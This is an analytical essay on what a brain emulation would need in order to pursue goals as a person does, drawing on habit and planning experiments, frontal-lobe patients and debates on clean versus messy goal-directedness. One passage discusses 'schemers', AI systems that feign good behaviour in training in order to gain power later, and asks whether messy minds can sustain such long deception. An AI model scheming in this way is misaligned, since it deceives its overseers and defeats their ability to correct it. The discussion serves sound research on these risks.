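Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the person expects it to achieve and how much they want that now. They call it a habit if the situation triggers it whether or not the person still wants the result. A woman who hails a taxi may have compared it with the bus, or she may hail one every morning without thinking, and the action looks the same either way. An emulation would need the brain's machinery for both kinds of action to behave as she does.

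### Rats that press for food they no longer want

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed an experiment that separates habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the outcome. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets less attractive. They let the rat eat its fill, or they pair the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
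3. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. Pressing no longer produces any food.

If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could learn by tasting them that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without that feedback, it will press less only if it knows that pressing brings pellets and takes into account what pellets are now worth to it. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they often keep pressing for food they no longer want.

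A full rat might also press less because it is sluggish. A recent experiment, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, controlled for this by feeding each mouse before two separate tests, once with the flavour it had earned by pressing and once with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had earned than after eating the other, although they ate about the same amount both times.

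The overtrained rat resembles Scott Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, except that the rat's response began as a way of getting food. But repetition alone doesn't always produce a habit. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats rewarded for making a certain number of presses remained goal-directed despite long training. Habits form more readily when food becomes available only after some time has passed, so that pressing faster earns little extra. The rat may then lose track of the connection between its pressing and the food.

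Brain damage can make a rat's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, depending on the area damaged. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, damaged one of two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area ignored the change in the food's value even after little training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic area still responded to the change after extensive training, when undamaged rats no longer did. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe a similar division in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Damage to its dorsomedial part makes habits appear early, while damage to its dorsolateral part preserves goal-directed behaviour. An undamaged rat seems to have both kinds of control at once, and its behaviour depends on the balance between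 them.

### Failed attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same shift in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. Only 31 people took part, and for years this was the only experiment to show that longer training makes human behaviour habitual.

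De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such an effect in five experiments and failed in all of them. In one, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. A signal on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the student, and checked whether the student still pressed the pedal for that side. The students with more practice were no more likely to press it.

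The last of the five experiments closely followed Tricomi's design, with 51 participants and with popcorn and M&Ms as the snacks. The three-day group pressed an average of 11,407 times during training, compared with 2,105 for the one-day group. Participants then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Compared with the end of training, the difference between their pressing rates for the two snacks grew by 1.41 presses a second in the one-day group and 1.39 in the three-day group. In a later, faster test, participants responded to the picture for the snack they still wanted on about 22 of 27 occasions, and to the other picture on fewer than 3.

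These results don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which forming a habit took 66 days on average, so three days may be too few. They also describe a field experiment in which people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. In the laboratory, people may form a habit but override it because they are paying attention. Tricomi's participants did the task in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to override a habit.

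More recent experiments have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training to a phone game, and longer training made participants less sensitive to a change in the reward's value. Those who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude around half of the participants in one version and 30% in another. Nobody has yet checked whether the responses in that task correspond to people's habits at home.

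In a devaluation test, someone may keep responding for an unwanted reward because of a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the behaviour looks the same. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on such tests. De Wit and colleagues suspect weak control, partly because one study linked patients' failures to poor knowledge of what their actions led to. An emulation could therefore seem more habitual than the original person because of a fault in its copied planning system, even if its habits were copied exactly.

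### The two-step task

A different experiment tries to measure how much planning goes into each choice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, asked 17 people to make a series of two-stage choices for money. In the first stage, a participant picks one of two symbols, which I'll call A and B. Each usually leads to a different coloured screen:

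| Choice | Chance of blue screen | Chance of pink screen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 30% |

Each screen offers two further options, and each option pays out with a probability that drifts slowly over the 201 rounds. The participant therefore has to track which options are currently good and how to reach them.

Daw and colleagues compared two ways of valuing A and B. A model-free learner remembers how well each choice has turned out in the past and ignores the route by which the reward came. A model-based learner uses a world model, here the chances in the table, to work out what each choice is likely to lead to. Researchers often treat model-free learning as the mechanism behind habits and model-based learning as the mechanism behind goal-directed action. The task's formula mixes the two values:

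Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

Q_MB(a) is the model-based value of choice a, Q_MF(a) is its model-free value, and w is the weight on planning, from 0 for none to 1 for nothing else. The model-based value is

Q_MB(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

where P(s | a) is the chance that choice a leads to screen s, and V(s) is the value of the best option on that screen.

Suppose a participant's value estimates all start at 0.5, a win counts as 1, and she moves each estimate halfway towards what she has just experienced. She picks A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, chooses an option there and wins.

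1. The winning option on the blue screen rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The pink screen stays at 0.5.
2. In the simplest model-free rule, A also rises to 0.75 because it came before a win. B stays at 0.5.
3. The model-based value of A is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.575. The value of B is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, because B is the more reliable route to the blue screen.
4. With w = 0.39, the combined value of A is 0.39 × 0.575 + 0.61 × 0.75 = 0.68, and the combined value of B is 0.39 × 0.675 + 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.57.

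She will probably choose A again. If w were above about 0.71, B would have the higher value and she would probably switch. People's choices after a win that followed an unusual transition are therefore especially informative about w.

The median weight in the experiment was 0.39, and a mixture of the two methods fitted the choices better than either alone. Individuals varied, with the middle half between 0.29 and 0.59. Later studies have also found mixtures, although the weight differs between groups. The average in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* was 0.63. The original task may also have understated people's ability to plan, because planning earned participants little extra money, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out.

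Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) raised a more serious challenge in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They had noticed results in a similar task that neither kind of learning could explain, and suspected that participants had misunderstood the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about physical causes and effects. Participants given the story behaved much more like pure planners, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

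They also used simulations to show that a planner with false beliefs about the task can look like a mixture of planning and model-free learning. Suppose the woman in the example concludes from her lucky trip that A now leads to the blue screen 80% of the time. Planning alone then gives A a value of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is more than B's 0.675, so she repeats A. The standard analysis would count her choice as evidence of model-free learning, even though she planned correctly from a mistaken belief.

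Hare and Feher da Silva make a good case that the weight w does not directly measure how habitual someone is. Two studies cited by de Wit and colleagues also support this view. In them, people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when a reward lost its value, while the strength of their model-free learning made no difference. People clearly use world models to choose actions, which is the part of the finding that matters most for agency in the broad sense. It is much less certain that the rest of their behaviour comes from a separate habit system that works as the formula describes.

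### What damage to the frontal lobes removes

Each choice in these tasks takes a few seconds, but strategic behaviour takes hours or years. It involves choosing actions because they serve a long plan, and keeping to that plan as circumstances change. The best-known evidence about what this requires comes from people with frontal lobe damage.

In 1991, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage from head injuries. All three did well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on a range of tests for frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess then gave them tasks closer to everyday life. In one, the patients went to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread and finding out an exchange rate, and a few rules to follow. In another, they had 15 minutes to make some progress on six simple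 desk tasks.

None of the individual jobs was hard, but the patients did badly on both tasks. They typically spent too long on one job and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory for the instructions and lack of motivation. They proposed that the patients could form an intention but had trouble returning to it later unless something in their surroundings prompted them. A person can do very well on an ordinary intelligence test without having to do this unprompted, because the examiner presents each question and says when to move on.

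John Duncan and colleagues studied a related failure, which they called goal neglect. In their 1996 experiments, participants watched pairs of letters and numbers flash on a screen and read out the letters on one side. Towards the end of each sequence, a plus or minus sign told them which side to read from next. Some people ignored the sign, even though they could explain the rule correctly when asked. They remembered the instruction, but it did not control what they did. Patients with frontal damage often made this error, and so did some healthy people who scored poorly on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

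That last result complicates the idea that Shallice and Burgess had found intelligence without strategy. Vocabulary and general knowledge count for a lot on standard intelligence tests, and frontal damage may not affect them. In 1995, Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie reported on three frontal patients who had very high scores on a standard test but scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. So the apparent gap between intelligence and strategy may partly reflect a difference between retained knowledge and the ability to solve new problems.

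Differences in fluid intelligence don't seem to explain the whole gap. In 2010, María Roca, Duncan and colleagues compared a larger group of frontal patients with healthy people of similar fluid intelligence. The patients' difficulties disappeared on several traditional tests, but some remained on a task that required them to divide their time among several jobs, much like the desk work Shallice and Burgess had set. Fluid intelligence helps people pursue goals, but managing several at once probably requires something more.

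In the 1980s, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described a more dramatic loss of control. Some of his patients with frontal damage picked up and used whatever he put in front of them, without being asked. A patient already wearing glasses might put on a second pair. When Lhermitte took two patients to places such as an apartment and a gift shop, they acted as if they had been told to respond to their surroundings. He called this environmental dependency.

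These patients still had skills, since using a tool or cutlery takes a well-organised sequence of movements. But seeing an object was enough to trigger the sequence, whether or not it served any purpose they had. Lhermitte's method may have exaggerated the effect. If a doctor silently hands a patient a comb, the patient could reasonably think the doctor wants him to use it, and some of the patients gave explanations of this kind. Shallice and colleagues later described a patient who also used nearby objects while he was supposed to be doing something else, which is harder to explain as an attempt to do what the doctor wanted.

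Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, can interfere with planning, as frontal damage can. Dolan and Dayan describe people with hippocampal damage who have great difficulty imagining possible futures. Someone with this problem could keep an intention in mind and still have trouble working out what they would need to do next week to carry it out.

This is strong evidence that a person can keep much of what intelligence tests measure while losing the ability to organise an afternoon. Even one well-studied patient can establish that this separation is possible, but Shallice and Burgess studied only three, chosen because the contrast was striking, so their cases can't show how common it is. Head injuries also tend to damage more than one area, so the cases don't show exactly which part of the brain the lost ability depends on. Nor do they show that the reverse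 can happen, where a patient runs errands superbly but can barely reason.

### Inborn drives and learned plans

The experiments so far explain how a person gets from wanting something to acting on it, but not why she wants it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe, offers an explanation in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, an update to a series he first published in 2022.

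Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex, which he thinks starts life with powerful learning methods but no useful knowledge. The steering part, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Its signals train the rest of the brain much as a reward function trains an AI system. In this picture, the woman came to want to work at a particular company by learning that a job brings money, comfort and other people's respect. These matter to her because of drives she was born with.

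An old experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe fits this division well. Experimenters trained thirsty rats that had no shortage of salt to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned that the lever delivered salt, which was of no use to them during training, and a new bodily need gave that knowledge value without further practice.

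Byrnes thinks that friendship and a sense of justice also come from inborn drives, by a longer route. He gives several reasons:

- If programmers gave MuZero, a game-playing program, a reward of zero for everything, it would act at random forever. It wouldn't start to care about justice.
- Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have found cells that control aggression.
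- A cortex without drives could learn only how the world is, and Byrnes agrees with David Hume that nobody can derive how things ought to be from that alone.

The drives also help explain why most people are not ruthless, in the sense of treating everything and everyone as a means to some distant end. Byrnes argues that people find it rewarding when others think well of them, a drive he calls approval reward. Over time, they also come to take pride in doing what someone they admire, perhaps a cartoon character, would approve of, even when nobody is watching.

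Suppose the woman could get the job by spreading a lie about a friend who had also applied. A planner who cared only about getting the job would weigh the chance of success against the chance of being caught. The woman would probably reject the idea before making that comparison, because the thought of lying about a friend is unpleasant in itself. On Byrnes's account, she cares about the future but also about what she is doing now and what kind of person it makes her. These present concerns compete with her long-term goals, so she seldom sacrifices everything else to any one of them.

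Byrnes doesn't think this is all a disguised pursuit of status. He argues that status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, since the cortex has to learn what other people's opinions are before anything in the brain can respond to them. In his view, status-seeking, avoiding blame and following norms all grow out of the same simpler drive. That seems plausible, and it also suggests that the drive to be liked can support ruthless projects as well as prevent them, since someone whose friends admire cruelty might gain approval by being cruel.

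### Objections to Byrnes's account

Many scientists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists among his opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as well as Joshua Tenenbaum and others who build computational models of thought. They think evolution supplied the mind with specialised abilities or knowledge, which learning then refines. Others compare the newborn cortex to a partly trained AI model. If these critics are right, some of a person's goals may depend on structures in the cortex that a simple reward signal did not create.

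Brains change with experience, but as Byrnes himself warns, this doesn't establish his view, because almost any system that stores information has parts that change. A video game, for example, keeps track of a player's health and inventory without having learned how to play. To support his view, researchers would have to show that useful content in the cortex is learned rather than already there.

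Some of his reasons for tracing every motive to the hypothalamus and brainstem are stronger than others. The MuZero example makes it likely that a learning system needs some source of value, but it doesn't show where in the brain that source is. Hume's principle concerns logical inference, and a brain could have values built into its cortex without violating it. The cell groups in rodents are better evidence because they show that small inborn circuits can produce social behaviour, though caring for pups is very different from refusing to lie about a friend.

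Findings from the two-step task also complicate simple accounts in which rewards train the brain. Daw and colleagues recorded activity in the ventral striatum, which many neuroscientists associate with model-free learning. The signal there reflected predictions from participants' knowledge of the task as well as how past choices had turned out, though the researchers had expected only the latter. The predictions had a stronger influence on the signal in people whose choices showed more planning. This result doesn't refute Byrnes, because he proposes a form of model-based learning that nobody has fully worked out. But it suggests that a person's beliefs help shape the signals that train her, and that the learning and steering parts of the brain may be hard to separate.

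The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* notes that neuroscientists can identify circuits for fighting or mating but know much less about how an animal balances many competing objectives over days or weeks. Byrnes gives a reasonable account of where the objectives come from, but it is less clear how they combine into a lasting plan. The patients with frontal damage suggest that this process can fail even when someone still wants the result.

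Much of this dispute would not matter if engineers had a perfect brain scan, because an exact copy of an adult's brain would preserve both what she inherited and what she learned, even if nobody knew which was which. The dispute matters if the scan is imperfect and engineers have to fill the gaps. If Byrnes is right, they could perhaps start from a typical human hypothalamus and adjust it to the individual, but replacing her cortex with a typical one would lose most of what she knows and the particular things she has come to want.

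### What an emulation would have to reproduce

An emulation would need several things to work together to pursue goals as the original person did. The table lists what might go wrong if one were missing and how researchers could find out.

| What the emulation needs | Likely behaviour without it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what its actions lead to | It repeats actions that used to work | Change the value of a result and see whether its choices change before it gets any feedback |
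| Drives that respond to its current needs | It can describe what would happen but doesn't care, or wants the same things at all times | Simulate thirst and see whether it starts to value drinks it had previously ignored |
| The ability to return to an intention after a delay | It answers questions well but leaves projects unfinished | Give it several errands and no reminders |
| Control over responses to nearby objects | It uses whatever it sees | Leave tempting but irrelevant tools in its virtual room |
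| The person's social drives | It makes similar plans with fewer scruples, or neglects other people's opinions | Offer it a chance to gain by cheating when it believes nobody will know |

A long conversation would miss some of these faults. An emulation with damage like that of Shallice and Burgess's patients could discuss its past, pass an intelligence test and describe a sensible plan for the week, and its friends might be convinced that the copying had worked. The problem would appear days later, when the emulation had not done what it planned. Any serious test of the copying premise therefore has to last long enough to include delays and interruptions, and leave the emulation to manage its own time.

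The emulation's results would also have to match those of the particular person scanned, since healthy people differ in how much they seem to plan in the two-step task and how easily they lose track of an instruction. Ideally, researchers would test the original several times before the scan to learn how much her results varied from day to day. They would also have to explain the tasks carefully, since a difference in understanding could look like a difference in planning.

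Habits need copying too. They save effort and form part of what people recognise as a person's character. A copy without them might have to work out how to make coffee every morning. It might also be harder to distract from its aims, whereas one would expect a damaged brain to be easier to distract.

Experiments on rats suggest that this could actually happen. Killcross and Coutureau found that rats with infralimbic damage stayed goal-directed when healthy rats had formed habits. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control* reports that inflammation in part of the striatum also prevented rats from forming habits. If researchers can identify the corresponding human circuits, a copying error in them might make an emulation pursue whatever it wanted at the time more persistently than the original person would, though that alone would not make it an agent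 in the strict sense.

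## Whether a messy internal structure limits strategic behaviour

The brain's systems for habit, planning and motivation overlap and have no sharp boundaries. This untidiness might limit what people can do. If a person's goals depend on her moods, habits and surroundings, she may be unable to pursue any one goal long enough to carry out an elaborate plan. A faithful emulation would inherit the untidiness and any limit it imposes.

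### Three meanings of "modular"

A common way to put the point is that the mind is not modular, but "modular" can mean at least three things.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the word in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are faculties that work without access to most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because knowing the measurement doesn't affect the part of the visual system that judges length. Fodor thought perception and language comprehension work like this but planning doesn't. When the woman with the job interview decides how to get there, anything she knows might matter, including a friend's remark last week about roadworks. A planner that couldn't use such facts would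 be worse at strategy, so in this sense a lack of modularity helps.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, described a looser kind of separation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with each other. For example, in a block of flats with thin partitions inside each flat and thick walls between flats, temperatures even out quickly within a flat but slowly across the building.

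Simon thought complex systems tend to have this structure because it makes them easier to assemble. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts and who must put down their work whenever a customer rings. One builds each watch as a single piece, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. If there is a 1% chance of a call as he adds each part, his chance of finishing a watch on any attempt is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The other builds stable blocks of ten parts. His chance of finishing each block without a call is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and when a customer does ring, he loses only the block he is working on.

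The third meaning concerns a goal slot, a separate part of a mind that holds its goal and could be changed without changing the mind's abilities. A satnav has one, because when the driver types in a new address, the same maps and route-finding program direct her there. A mind could have a goal slot without having Fodor's sealed-off faculties. It could also consist of Simon's nearly independent parts but have no goal slot, because its goals were spread across all of them.

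### How modular the brain is

The main evidence against dedicated faculties is what neuroscientists call neural reuse. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments, sorted into eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. A typical large region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, is also active when people prepare a movement or recognise someone else's. Anderson suggests this is because evolution and learning tend to find new uses for old circuits instead of building new ones.

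This makes it unlikely that most regions of the cortex have only one job each. It is weaker evidence about Fodor's main claim, since one region could contribute to several processes that are each sealed off. Brain scans also average over huge numbers of neurons, so two separate but adjacent circuits can look like one circuit with two uses. Some areas do seem to specialise. A patch on the underside of the brain responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects, and people with damage near it may fail to recognise their own family while still recognising a cup or a chair.

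The brain looks more like Simon's block of flats. Researchers who map it as a network find clusters of regions with many connections within each cluster and fewer between them, plus a few hubs that link the clusters. Damage to one part often leaves other abilities largely intact, as with the frontal-lobe patients who did well on intelligence tests but couldn't organise their errands.

Nobody has found a goal slot in the brain, although people can do some of what one would allow. If a friend asks the woman to buy stamps instead of bread, she uses the same knowledge of the town to find a post office. Bodily needs can also redirect old knowledge, as when the salt-deprived rats began to work harder at a lever they had learned to associate with salt. But these examples involve only a change of errand or appetite. Her love for her children affects what she notices, what she remembers, which ideas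 she can bear to think about and what she aims at. It is hard to imagine an engineer replacing that love with a love of something else and leaving the rest of her mind as it was.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a mind cleanly goal-directed if it divides into a goal slot and a "goal-pursuing engine" that contains its world model, reasoning and other abilities. In a messy mind, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by different situations. This makes it hard to tell which of its goals are final and which are only means, or to separate either kind from its beliefs and skills.

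Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy minds. Even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals of their own, so a mind can look clean or messy depending on how closely one examines it. He also compares the distinction with an older one, between more and less "sphexish" behaviour. The term comes from a digger wasp that reportedly leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow while it checks inside for problems. If someone moves the prey a few centimetres away, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and may do so dozens of times. The better behaviour adapts to such changes, the less sphexish it is.

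Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can often make a decent attempt at a new kind of task after hearing it described, which takes an ability to reason toward many different ends. But they also take cookies without deciding to, trade bonds by gut instinct and tell the truth without first calculating whether honesty will benefit them.

This mixture may be efficient, because quick rules work well in a familiar environment and explicit reasoning is more useful when conditions change. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who thinks through every trade, even if the same instincts would fail badly in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects AI systems at or somewhat above human level to remain partly messy. He doesn't find this reassuring, because some people seek power even though human minds are messy too.

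He does think messiness could make it harder to act for an ulterior motive. Suppose Bob and Fred apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but he enjoys the tasks themselves. They are equally clever and strong, but Fred will probably do the job better, because the compassion behind Bob's goal will also make him hesitate over each cage and feel sick.

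Carlsmith uses "schemers" to mean AI systems that behave well in training because they have calculated that this will bring them power later. He tentatively suggests that scheming takes a less messy mind than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful system can rely on good habits, but a schemer has to drop the same good behaviour once it stops serving the plan, so its reasoning must control its habits. But spies and people who dislike their jobs manage something similar, and Carlsmith doesn't press the point.

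### The argument that messy minds lapse

Carlsmith's examples suggest a more general argument that messy minds are bad at strategy:

1. To carry out a long plan, a mind must let one goal govern its choices in many different contexts.
2. In a messy mind, each goal is tied to particular contexts.
3. So when the context changes, a messy mind will often stop acting on the goal.
4. A long plan fails if the planner often stops acting on its goal.

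If the goals in a messy mind often stop affecting what it does, such a mind would seldom carry out long plans. The idea that goals lapse in this way fits much of ordinary life. A woman means to spend the evening preparing for a job interview, but a friend rings and she goes out, and for a few hours wanting the job has no effect on what she does.

The first premise sets too strict a condition for strategic behaviour. A goal only has to govern the choices that the plan depends on, and most choices don't affect the plan. A medical student who wants to become a surgeon, for example, can choose what to have for lunch without thinking about surgery.

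The fourth premise depends on whether the planner can recover from a lapse. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the woman has a 10% chance of lapsing at each.

- If any lapse ruins the plan, it succeeds with a probability of 0.9^20, or 0.12.
- If she can notice each lapse and try that step once more, a step fails only 1% of the time, and the plan succeeds with a probability of 0.99^20, or 0.82.
- If she can try each step three times, the figure is 0.999^20, or 0.98.

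Like Simon's second watchmaker, she then loses only the piece she was working on. The calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is often false. If her friend rings every evening, she may go out every evening. But people can often prevent the next lapse. A smoker can give away his cigarettes, and a calendar can remind someone of a goal in a context that would not otherwise bring it to mind.

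Messy human minds can sustain strategic behaviour for decades. Kim Philby began working for Soviet intelligence in 1934, joined the British secret service in 1940 and rose to run its anti-Soviet section. He drank heavily and his private life was a muddle, yet he hid his real loyalty from most of his colleagues and friends until he fled to Moscow in 1963. Nobody would call his brain cleanly organised unless they said the same of all human brains, and then the argument that messiness limits strategic behaviour would not apply to human minds.

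Philby is an extreme case, and we remember him partly because he succeeded for so long. His Soviet contacts also helped by giving him tasks, and fear of prison must have reminded him to be careful. An emulation in a virtual office might have no handlers and fewer reminders. Still, the argument is that a messy structure prevents this kind of long deception, and a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it in that form.

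Messiness should still limit strategic behaviour somewhat, doing the most damage to plans that a single lapse can ruin. Guy Burgess, another Soviet spy, was drunken and reckless, and he lodged with Philby in Washington. When Burgess unexpectedly fled to Moscow in 1951, suspicion fell on Philby, who had to leave the service. Other long-term plans often leave room for recovery, as when a student misses a week of lectures and catches up. So an emulation of an ordinary person, like the person themselves, might manage a long career better than a long deception, which one careless remark at a party could expose.

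### Grace's case for weaker goals

A different reply is that a system can be useful without strong goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists reasons people expect advanced AI to be goal-directed. One is that goal-directed systems are economically valuable. Another is that a system with weak goals may face pressure to develop stronger ones, as described in coherence arguments such as the money pump. She doubts that either pressure leads all the way to a utility maximiser.

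She imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules that specify how it should move in each situation. With good enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidy, so it wouldn't find a bizarre new method, and it might be useless in a building its designers hadn't considered. It also wouldn't tend to become a more consistent agent unless one of the rules happened to start that process. Customers might prefer this weaker machine to a strict maximiser if the maximiser does damage whenever someone states its goal slightly wrong.

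*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply to her essay, quotes her description of a future in which AI systems often seem to be trying to do things but "rarely do anything shocking or galaxy-brained". According to the reply, such systems are possible but will probably appear only among the first generation that humans build, not among the later superintelligent ones.

Grace's example makes it plausible that weak goal-directedness can be stable and worth having. But it is only a limited answer to the argument about lapses, because her machine is bad at strategy and succeeds only because its designers anticipated the situations it would meet. A person can look for a new route when the old one closes, which takes more than a set of rules about how to move. People also have impulses that the machine lacks, including the impulse to become more disciplined. Whether an emulation would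 act on that impulse depends partly on how hard a copied brain is to edit, but any stability in its weak goal-directedness would have a different cause from the machine's.

### A network with several goals

Researchers can inspect the inside of an artificial network in ways they can't inspect a person's brain, so they can check whether a working system keeps its goals in one place. An early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examines a small network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network with the cheese always near the top right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the top right had worked equally well.

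When the cheese was not in the corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on details of the maze such as how far away the cheese was. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals, each only in some contexts. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, so no single channel held the goal.

Changing a single activation, one of the numbers the network computes as it runs, could still draw the mouse towards a chosen place. So a network can store a goal redundantly and in many places, and someone can still steer it with a small change. This makes a messy structure weaker evidence that nobody could redirect a network's goals.

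The network is far smaller than current AI systems and did nothing that resembles long-term planning. It could see the whole maze at every step, so it never had to remember an intention. Its goal did depend on context, which fits the second premise of the argument about lapses, but its behaviour does not test the claim that such a system would fail at strategy.

### The hot-mess survey

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that things tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. He argued that many fears about AI assume a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal much more consistently than any person or institution does. He described humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, as a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating behaviour.

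To test this, he recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning and didn't tell them the hypothesis.

1. Four of the roles were to draw up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Together the lists had 60 entries.
2. Five raters put all 60 in order of intelligence.
3. Six raters put them in order of coherence. He asked them how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entry's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entry was from being a self-undermining hot mess.

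The more intelligent one group of raters ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This was true separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models. The raters considered AI models much less coherent than living things of similar intelligence.

The survey measured opinions, and the raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot and suggests that people may mistake a clever creature's plans for confusion because they don't understand what it is trying to do. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do many more things that puzzle us.

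The wording of the question also favours simple things, because the first wording is close to the strict definition of an agent, and a single utility function can easily describe an organism that does very little. In a box with a lever that released water, a rat would probably learn to pull the lever, while a tree never would. The rat is harder to summarise, but it is better at getting what it needs in a new situation, and that ability is closer to strategy than simplicity is.

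Sohl-Dickstein also grants that a more intelligent entity could be less coherent and still more effective. He suggests treating effectiveness as roughly total ability multiplied by the fraction of it that is applied coherently. On an invented scale, a creature with an ability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with an ability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30. Humans may be less coherent than amoebas in this sense, but they can kill millions of amoebas by pouring bleach down a sink. So even if the survey's findings about coherence are correct, they don't establish that a clever, messy mind is a poor strategist.

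### Variable and repeated errors in AI models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same task many times and checked whether they made the same mistake each time. They divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers vary around that average. Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

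Error incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

If the variance is 0.12 and the squared bias is 0.04, the total error is 0.16 and the error incoherence is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. If the two numbers were reversed, the total error would still be 0.16, but the error incoherence would be 0.25, because most of the error would recur on every attempt.

For example, suppose two models each try repeatedly to write a program that passes ten tests. One always passes the same five, while the other has a 50% chance of passing each test on each attempt. Both pass half the tests on average, but the first has an error incoherence of 0. The second has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25 on each test, so its error incoherence is 0.5.

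The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025 but are no longer at the frontier. They fixed bugs in real software and answered difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

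Hägele and colleagues found the clearest pattern when they grouped tasks by how long the models spent on them. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a markedly larger share of the error in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

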